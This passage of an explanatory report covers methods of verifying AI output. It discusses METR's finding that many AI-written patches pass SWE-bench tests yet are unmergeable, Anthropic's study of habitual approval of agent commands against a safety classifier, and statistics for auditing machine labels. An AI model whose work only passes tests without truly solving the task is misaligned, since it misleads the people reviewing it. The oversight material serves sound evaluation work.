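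People still had to check whether even the 13 intended solutions were new, and nine turned out to be in the literature already. Checking whether a solution was new and addressed the right problem took the team longer than any other task. At one point the researchers counted nine new solutions, but further searches and advice from outside experts reduced the count to four.

The mathematicians also disagreed about what counts as a proof. When five of them graded an answer that relied on "standard comparison theorems" without spelling them out, four accepted it and one called it too loose. Discussion did not settle the matter, but Lean would have, because it would have required the missing steps.

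The kitchen robot's planner and instructor divide the work in a similar way. A mistake in the instructor's answer is like a mistake in a formal statement, because the planner will follow the answer exactly.

### Code that passes its tests

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study that compared automated tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models. The patches addressed real problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 265 had passed its tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

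To see how consistent maintainers are, METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' approval rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, and that maintainers would have merged its patches for about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. By that estimate, around four in ten patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. METR puts the share at roughly half.

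The adjustment accounts for good patches that maintainers reject, but not for bad ones they approve. If they approved one bad patch in ten, an approval rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the patches were good, not 50%, and the gap between the tests and the maintainers would be wider.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches. Some patches were badly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program, and some did not fix the problem. More thorough tests could catch the last two faults, but running the program shows little about whether the next developer can understand the code.

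In the study, Claude 4 Opus passed the tests clearly more often than its predecessor, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches. This was because, on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one wrote patches that worked but were badly written.

The maintainers probably didn't reject patches only over small details. They also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and rated about 85% of the human patches at 80% or more. When METR counted every AI patch above 80% as a success, the results were very similar.

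The tests in SWE-bench Verified, which people had screened for wrongly rejecting valid fixes, rarely did so. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 of the problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. By contrast, OpenAI found many tests in SWE-Bench Pro that rejected working solutions.

The study does not show how good today's models are, because the newest one it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each model had only one attempt. A human developer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it, and METR expects that feedback or better prompts would fix many of the faults in the models' patches. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made approval easier. Because the maintainers and the automated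 tests judged the same patches, the comparison is most useful for measuring what these tests missed.

### Permission prompts and habitual approval

METR's maintainers knew their projects well and had set aside time to review the code, whereas users of coding agents often check proposals in the middle of other work, dozens of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%.

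Most commands are harmless, so these rates alone do not show that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents.

Anthropic ran a study to measure how often people notice a dangerous command. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester decided. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a model that decides which actions to block.

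| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, so blocking a command whenever either flagged it would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

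People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in the session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change.

That decline could also occur with systems like the kitchen robot, which asked its instructor 51 questions to tidy one room. Almost a third of the robot's proposals were wrong, so the instructor had more reason to stay alert than a user of Claude Code, who may see fifty harmless commands in a row. Better proposals would leave fewer errors to catch, but might also make the instructor less likely to notice those that remain.

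A check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones, so the comparison must also include how many harmless commands each check blocks. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. If that rate still holds, the classifier approves 99.6% of harmless commands and 11% of dangerous ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that a command is harmless by about 9 (0.996 / 0.11). If people approve 97% of harmless commands, compared with 86.4% of dangerous ones, their approval multiplies the odds by about 1.1 (0.97 / 0.864).

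If dangerous commands are rare, most blocked commands would still be harmless. If 100 of 100,000 commands were dangerous, the classifier would stop 89 of them and about 400 harmless ones. Testers who performed as they did in the study would stop about 14 of the dangerous ones and, at a 3% rejection rate, about 3,000 harmless ones.

The size of the difference is uncertain for several reasons. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the results support a change it was making to the product. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have paid less attention than they would at work. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and the classifier may do worse on less obvious ones. In the earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Employees had refused some of those 52 actions themselves,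 so people do catch some dangerous commands in their own work.

The study is good evidence about people who click through a long series of requests. It does not measure what an expert would catch with ten minutes to examine one command. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Experts and a model grader on professional work

Tests and planted errors both need a known right answer. Much professional work has none, so researchers can only check whether a program's verdicts match those of experts. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, did this for tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a presentation or a spreadsheet. A typical task would take a professional about seven hours. Experts in the same occupation ranked finished pieces of work without being told which came from a person and which from a model.

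This kind of grading is expensive. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers collected three pieces of work from each model on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade every piece, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. If each took a separate hour at $80, the hourly cost of a software engineer in the earlier example, grading one model would cost about $158,000.

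Patwardhan and colleagues therefore trained a model to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The gap is wider after correcting for chance. If both outcomes are equally common, kappa is 0.42 between experts and 0.32 between the model and an expert. The researchers do not regard the model as a full substitute for experts, and they left some tasks out of the automated grading because of its limitations.

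Some of the disagreements were the experts' mistakes, so the agreement figures also do not mean that the model was wrong a third of the time.

### Why agreement understates a good verifier

Suppose that an automated verifier gives the right verdict on a share a of items, and that the human labels are right on a share b. If each verdict is either yes or no and the two make mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

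agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If a verifier is right 95% of the time and the labels it is measured against are right 90% of the time, the two agree 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86). The verifier's apparent error rate is then 14%, almost three times its true rate of 5%. A perfect verifier would score 90% against the same labels.

| True accuracy of the verifier | Agreement if labels are 100% right | 95% right | 90% right | 80% right |
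|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% |
| 80% | 80% | 77% | 74% | 68% |

Poor labels also make verifiers look more alike. A 15-point difference in true accuracy, from 80% to 95%, appears as 12 points when 90% of the labels are right and as 9 points when 80% are. A team could therefore easily conclude that the better verifier is not worth its price.

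In the example with 86% agreement, the verifier and the human label disagree on 14% of items. The verifier is right and the label wrong on 9.5% of all items, and the reverse is true on 4.5%. The verifier is therefore right in about two-thirds of disagreements, and a project that automatically sided with its annotators would keep the wrong label in those cases.

If the accuracy of the labels is known, the formula can be turned round to estimate the accuracy of the verifier:

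a = (agreement − (1 − b)) / (2b − 1).

The experts' agreement with one another allows a rough estimate of their accuracy, which GDPval does not measure separately. If every comparison has one right answer, and all experts are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, 71% agreement means that each expert is right about 82% of the time. The model's 66% agreement then implies that it is right about 75% of the time, so the gap in accuracy is larger than the five-point gap in agreement.

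By the same estimate, no grader could agree with individual experts more than about 82% of the time. Comparing the grader with the majority of three experts would raise that limit to about 92%. These figures are only a guide, because experts sometimes prefer different styles without either being wrong.

The 66% comes from a 2025 grader, and a current model may well do better. The tasks are still in use, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a version called GDPval-AA v2.1 among its evaluations. METR suspects that scores on GDPval-AA, like those on SWE-bench Verified, may overstate how useful a model is in real work.

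Agreement with human labels can make a verifier look more accurate than it is if the verifier makes the same mistakes as the annotators. This can happen when developers trained the verifier on those labels, or when annotators saw its answers first and anchored on them. Suppose the verifier is wrong on 5% of items and the labels are wrong on 10%. If all the verifier's mistakes fall on mislabelled items, the two agree on 95% of items. If none do, they agree on 85%. The verifier is equally accurate in both cases, and the agreement rate alone cannot show how many mistakes they share. To find shared mistakes, an expert has to examine some of the items on which the verifier and the labels agree, as well as those on which they differ.

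## Combining a small human sample with automated checks

When a program has labelled every item, a project can usually have people check a few hundred of them. People can correct the labels most likely to be wrong or estimate how many are wrong overall. A sample chosen for one purpose is usually a poor choice for the other, so a project should decide how much time to give to each.

### Sending people the doubtful items

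Suppose a model labels 10,000 items and gets 1,000 of them wrong, and people have time to check 2,000. If they check a random 2,000, they see about 200 of the errors, and correcting 90% of those leaves about 820. If the project instead picks 2,000 doubtful items that contain 600 of the errors, the same correction rate leaves 460. Choosing items this way is called routing. A robot that asks its user only when several answers remain plausible does the same thing.

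The usual signs of doubt are low confidence and disagreement between automated checks. In *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop*, Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues (2025) tested routing by disagreement on the Computer Science Knowledge Graph, a database of 41 million statements that a program extracted from research papers. A typical statement is that text classification includes text processing. The program already used a trained classifier to check statements found in only a few papers, and a set of rules about which kinds of things can be related. The researchers added language models and people to these checks in nine ways.

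The main test used 3,600 statements labelled by three senior researchers and treated the majority label as correct. A repeat test used 600 of these statements, with four newly recruited PhD researchers as reviewers. In the table, precision is the share of accepted statements that are right, and recall is the share of right statements that are accepted.

| Who decides | Precision | Recall | F1 | Statements people judged | F1 in the repeat |
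|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing checks | 75% | 79% | 77% | 0 | 75% |
| GPT-4o alone | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 69% |
| Existing checks, then GPT-4o must also approve | 87% | 62% | 72% | 0 | 70% |
| Existing checks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet deciding the less certain statements | 74% | 87% | 80% | 0 | 79% |
| The same, with people deciding when Claude and the checks disagree | 78% | 86% | 82% | 444 | 79% |
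| One person judges everything | 88% | 87% | 87% | 3,600 | 64% (estimated) |

Requiring GPT-4o's approval raised precision by 12 points but lowered F1 by 5, because GPT-4o also rejected many correct statements. Sending disagreements to people raised F1 by 5 points, and people judged only 12% of the statements.

However, letting Claude settle the same disagreements achieved most of that gain, raising F1 by 3 points. The main test also favoured the human reviewers, because the researchers simulated a reviewer by picking one of the three senior researchers' labels at random, and those labels also determined the correct answer. In the repeat, real reviewers judged 75 disputed statements and F1 stayed at 79%. With the other two models, the reviewers raised F1 by at most one point.

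The new reviewers accepted far fewer statements than the senior researchers had, perhaps because they were less experienced or applied a stricter standard. Sending disputed items to reviewers helps only if they judge those items better than the model does, and disputed items are often the hard ones. A project should therefore test its reviewers on some disputed items before paying them to review thousands.

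Routing worked better on a task with clearer answers. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) used it to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two models from different companies read each page. The system accepts any field they agree on, such as a doctor's address, and a person decides the rest after looking at the page and both readings. A second pair of models and another person do the same work separately, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

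On one page with about 380 fields, the two people who settled disagreements between models corrected 70 and 100 fields, and the final reviewer corrected 16. Single models got between 4.4% and 14.1% of words wrong. After one person had settled the disagreements, the error rate was 3.0% for one pair of models and 0.8% for the other, and after the final review it was 0.3%. The second comparison also revealed a whole entry that one person had accidentally left blank. The test was small, and the final reviewer was also one of the two people who had settled disagreements.

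In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label six datasets of images, texts and questions about medical scans. A critic model then estimated the probability that each label was wrong, and people replaced the labels most likely to be wrong. The critic could be the model that wrote the labels or a different one, and a different one usually worked best.

The researchers judged the result by training small models on the labels. On a set of everyday photographs, a model trained on human labels was right 88.7% of the time, one trained on GPT-4o's labels 81.6%, and one trained on the corrected labels, for which people had reviewed 11.5% of the photographs, 88.0%. On five of the six datasets, models trained on the corrected labels came within two percentage points of those trained on human labels, with people reviewing between 10% and 34% of the items. The researchers set the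 share of items reviewed in each dataset equal to GPT-4o's error rate, which a team without a full set of human labels would have to estimate. Wrong labels also do less harm when used for training than when stored permanently.

A small labelled sample can help set the threshold for sending model ratings to human review. In *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, Tavakoli and Zamani (2025) had four models rate questions that a search engine might ask to clarify an ambiguous query. They combined the models' average stated confidence with the spread between the models, and used human labels on 10% of the data to decide which ratings needed review. This reduced human effort by 24% to 45% with little loss of quality, even though the models' confidence was often poorly calibrated.

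### Errors that routing never shows to anyone

In the example with 10,000 items, 400 of the errors are among the 8,000 items that nobody checks. More careful reviewers could at most reduce the total from 460 to 400. In those 400 cases, the model was confident in its wrong answer or two models agreed on it.

One error got through both stages of Yi's system. A name in the directory was hyphenated across two lines, and three of the four models read the hyphen as a faded letter t. In one pair, both models wrote "Taitbout", so the system accepted it. In the other pair, the models disagreed, and the person who settled the disagreement also chose "Taitbout". Because the two results matched, the final reviewer had no reason to look at the name.

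Yi estimates the risk of such errors by multiplying the two models' error rates. Rates of 8.7% and 4.4% give 0.4%, or fewer than one field in 250. This calculation assumes that the models make mistakes independently, but language models often make the same mistakes. If half of the more accurate model's errors also appeared in the other model's output, 2.2% of the fields would be wrong without any disagreement between the models, almost six times the estimate.

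Having a person label everything costs more but avoids much of this problem. In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) had an expert and a language model separately label which of 1,615 claims from an online forum deserved fact-checking. When they disagreed, or the model gave inconsistent answers, a second expert decided without knowing which label came from the model. A confident mistake by the model can then escape review only if the first expert makes it too. But the best model agreed with the first expert on only about 59% of the claims, so the second expert would still have had to judge at least four in ten.

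### How large an audit sample has to be

An audit sample is a random selection of items that people check to estimate the quality of the whole. After routing, the sample is most useful when drawn from the items the system accepted without review.

Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, used both routing and an audit to build an answer key for information in 23 clinical trial protocols. GPT-5 compared one human-written and two machine-written versions of each entry, chose or wrote a final version, and gave a confidence score. Experts reviewed the 40 entries with the lowest confidence and confirmed 35. They also reviewed 24 random entries from the rest and confirmed all 24. The researchers concluded that the answer key was about as accurate as one that two people had made independently by hand.

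Twenty-four entries are too few to support that conclusion. If a share e of the entries is wrong, the probability that n random entries are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 12%, an audit of 24 entries would find no errors about 5% of the time. The result therefore rules out only error rates above about 12%, at 95% confidence. Since the experts overturned 12.5% of the entries with the lowest confidence, the audit is weak evidence that the remaining entries were more accurate.

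The upper limit when an audit finds no errors is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The table gives the number of items needed to rule out a particular error rate at 95% confidence:

| Error rate to rule out | Items needed if none is wrong | Items needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the collection, so auditing a million facts takes about as much work as auditing ten thousand. At the rates calculated earlier for the two imaginary projects, 299 checks would cost about $170 for short comments and $17,600 for code.

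Yi audited 60 fields on which two models had agreed, one from each column of the final dataset, and found no errors. The error rate could still be almost 5%, or more than 500 errors in about 11,000 such fields, though the comparison with the other pair of models might have caught some of them. The dataset was also easier than the directories as a whole, because Yi had dropped columns on which the models agreed less often.

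These limits hold only if the auditors notice every error. If they notice only 80%, a clean audit of 24 items rules out error rates above about 15%, not 12%. The auditors should also label items without seeing the model's labels, which could anchor their judgments.

An audit can also improve the routing. If three of the errors it finds involve hyphenated names, the project can send every hyphenated name to a person.

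### Correcting the machine's average

An audit of a few hundred items gives only a rough estimate, and the machine's labels on the other items can make it more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call their method for this *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For an average, it is a version of the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used:

estimate = average machine label over all items + average of (human label − machine label) over the sample.

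Suppose a model judges 10,000 proposed facts and rates 82% of them right. People check a random 400. They change 32 of the model's verdicts (8%) from right to wrong and 8 (2%) from wrong to right. If right counts as 1 and wrong as 0, the average difference between the human and model verdicts is 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06, so the corrected estimate is 82% − 6% = 76%.

The 95% margin depends on how much the differences vary in the sample and how much the machine's labels vary over all the items:

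1. The differences have a variance of 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964.
2. The machine's labels have a variance of 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476.
3. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.0964/400 + 0.1476/10,000) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

If people rated 76% of the sample correct and the project used only their labels, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24/400) = 0.042, or 4.2 points. Reducing that to 3.1 points without automated checks would take about 710 human labels instead of 400.

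The estimate is valid even if the machine's labels are inaccurate, but the margin shrinks only if they are accurate. If people changed 20% of the machine's labels from right to wrong and 14% from wrong to right, the estimate would still be 76%, but the margin would be 5.7 points, worse than with the human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this with a parameter that sets how much weight the machine's labels get. In this example the weight would be close to zero, and the margin would return to about 4.2 points.

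The correction adjusts the average but does not show which labels are wrong. In the first example, the model rated 8,200 facts right, and about 800 of those are wrong. A manufacturer could use the corrected average of 76% to decide whether the collection is good enough to load into a robot, but if it isn't, someone still has to find the errors.

### Why the sample has to be random

The correction assumes that the machine is wrong about as often in the sample as elsewhere. If people check the 400 least certain items, they may overturn a net 25% of the verdicts, and the estimate would fall to 57% even though 76% of the facts are right.

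A project can still check doubtful items more often if it knows each item's chance of selection. Suppose the model has low confidence in 1,000 of the 10,000 facts, and people check 200 of those and 200 of the other 9,000. Their corrections lower the share rated right by 24 points among the low-confidence facts and by 4 points among the others. Each low-confidence fact had a 1 in 5 chance of selection and each of the others 1 in 45, so the project should count each checked fact as 5 facts in the first group and 45 in the second. The weighted correction is 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 4 = 6 points, which again gives 76%. An unweighted average would give a correction of 14 points.

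Such a sample also lets people correct more errors. If they overturn 32% of the low-confidence verdicts they check and 7.6% of the others, they correct 79 errors in total, compared with 40 in a simple random sample. However, the margin of error grows from 3.1 to about 3.5 percentage points, because most of the facts are outside the low-confidence group and people check a smaller share of them.

Weighting can't help if some items have no chance of selection, as when people see only items below a confidence threshold. Very small chances also cause problems, because a few items then get very large weights. One version of ACT set each item's chance of review in proportion to its estimated error and weighted the training accordingly. On photographs of cars, the resulting model was right 11.5% of the time, compared with 86.0% when people reviewed every item whose estimated error was above a threshold.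 Using the threshold worked better for training, but it gives no information about errors in the items below it.

The model also has to label the sample the same way it labels the rest of the data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states that the method is valid only if the predictions do not depend on the data used for the estimate. If a team keeps rewriting its prompt until the model agrees with people on the 400 checked facts, the model's accuracy on those facts will overstate its accuracy on the other 9,600. The team should tune the prompt on a separate set.

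### False conclusions from uncorrected labels

Machine errors matter even more when a project compares groups. Suppose that 20% of the comments on each of two websites are hostile, and a model finds 90% of those. It also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments on the first site and 10% on the second, perhaps because people there use more slang. The model labels 92% of comments correctly overall, but it flags 22% as hostile on the first site and 26% on the second. This false difference is statistically significant with 1,000 comments from each site, and it looks almost certain with 10,000 from each.

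In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, producing 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each result with the one from human labels.

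Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest models about half the time. These error rates give equal weight to comparisons with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the comparisons where the human labels showed none. Among comparisons with a real difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% and reversed it in 4%.

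On one task, even labels with an F1 of 96% led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. The risk was highest for results close to the threshold of statistical significance. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and current ones would make fewer labelling errors, but a small error rate can still produce a false difference between groups if the errors fall mostly in one of them.

The researchers also compared 21 ways of using a small number of human labels. With 100 human labels alone, false differences appeared about 10% of the time. Adding uncorrected machine labels for all the other items raised that rate to between 30% and 40%. Statistical corrections similar to the one above reduced false differences to the intended level, but the miss rate for real differences rose by up to 60 percentage points.

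The higher number of misses is probably not a fault in the corrections. An uncorrected analysis treats thousands of machine labels as exact, so it finds many differences, both real and false. If the machine's labels are poor, a corrected analysis can be little more precise than one based on the human sample alone. Baumann and colleagues found that even 1,000 human labels, used alone, left about a 20% risk of a wrong conclusion. A team looking for small differences therefore needs a large human sample or a very accurate model, and should use a correction in either case.

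They also found that choosing among models and prompts could produce a false difference in 94% of the comparisons where no real difference existed. A team should therefore choose its model and prompt before it sees the results, and report any others it tried.

### Deciding whether a model can replace an annotator

Some projects want to stop using human labels for a task altogether. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this decision. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

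1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, compare how well the model and that annotator each match the remaining annotators.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of the model. The researchers suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
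4. Repeat this for every annotator, adjusting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items the model matches the other annotators better than one annotator does on 12, worse on 18, and equally well on 70. Counting ties for both, the model scores 82% and the annotator 88%. If the annotator is an expert, the allowance is 20 points, so the model has to beat 68%, which it does by a significant margin. If the annotator is a crowdworker, the allowance is 10 points, so the model has to beat 78%, and a lead of four points on 100 items could easily be chance. Because the allowance can decide whether the model passes, a project should choose it before looking at the data.

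The researchers tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them, though on one only when the prompt included worked examples. Results also varied within a task. When the models described photographs of skin lesions, they passed on questions about colour but had trouble with questions about shape, such as whether the lesion was symmetrical. A project should therefore test models on each question separately.

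A pass means the model agrees with the group about as well as one of its members does. The group could still be wrong, and the model's errors could still fall mostly on one kind of item and distort a comparison.

The original test was designed for projects where the same annotators label every item, which is uncommon in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement falls by more than an acceptable amount. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in about half of the real cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.
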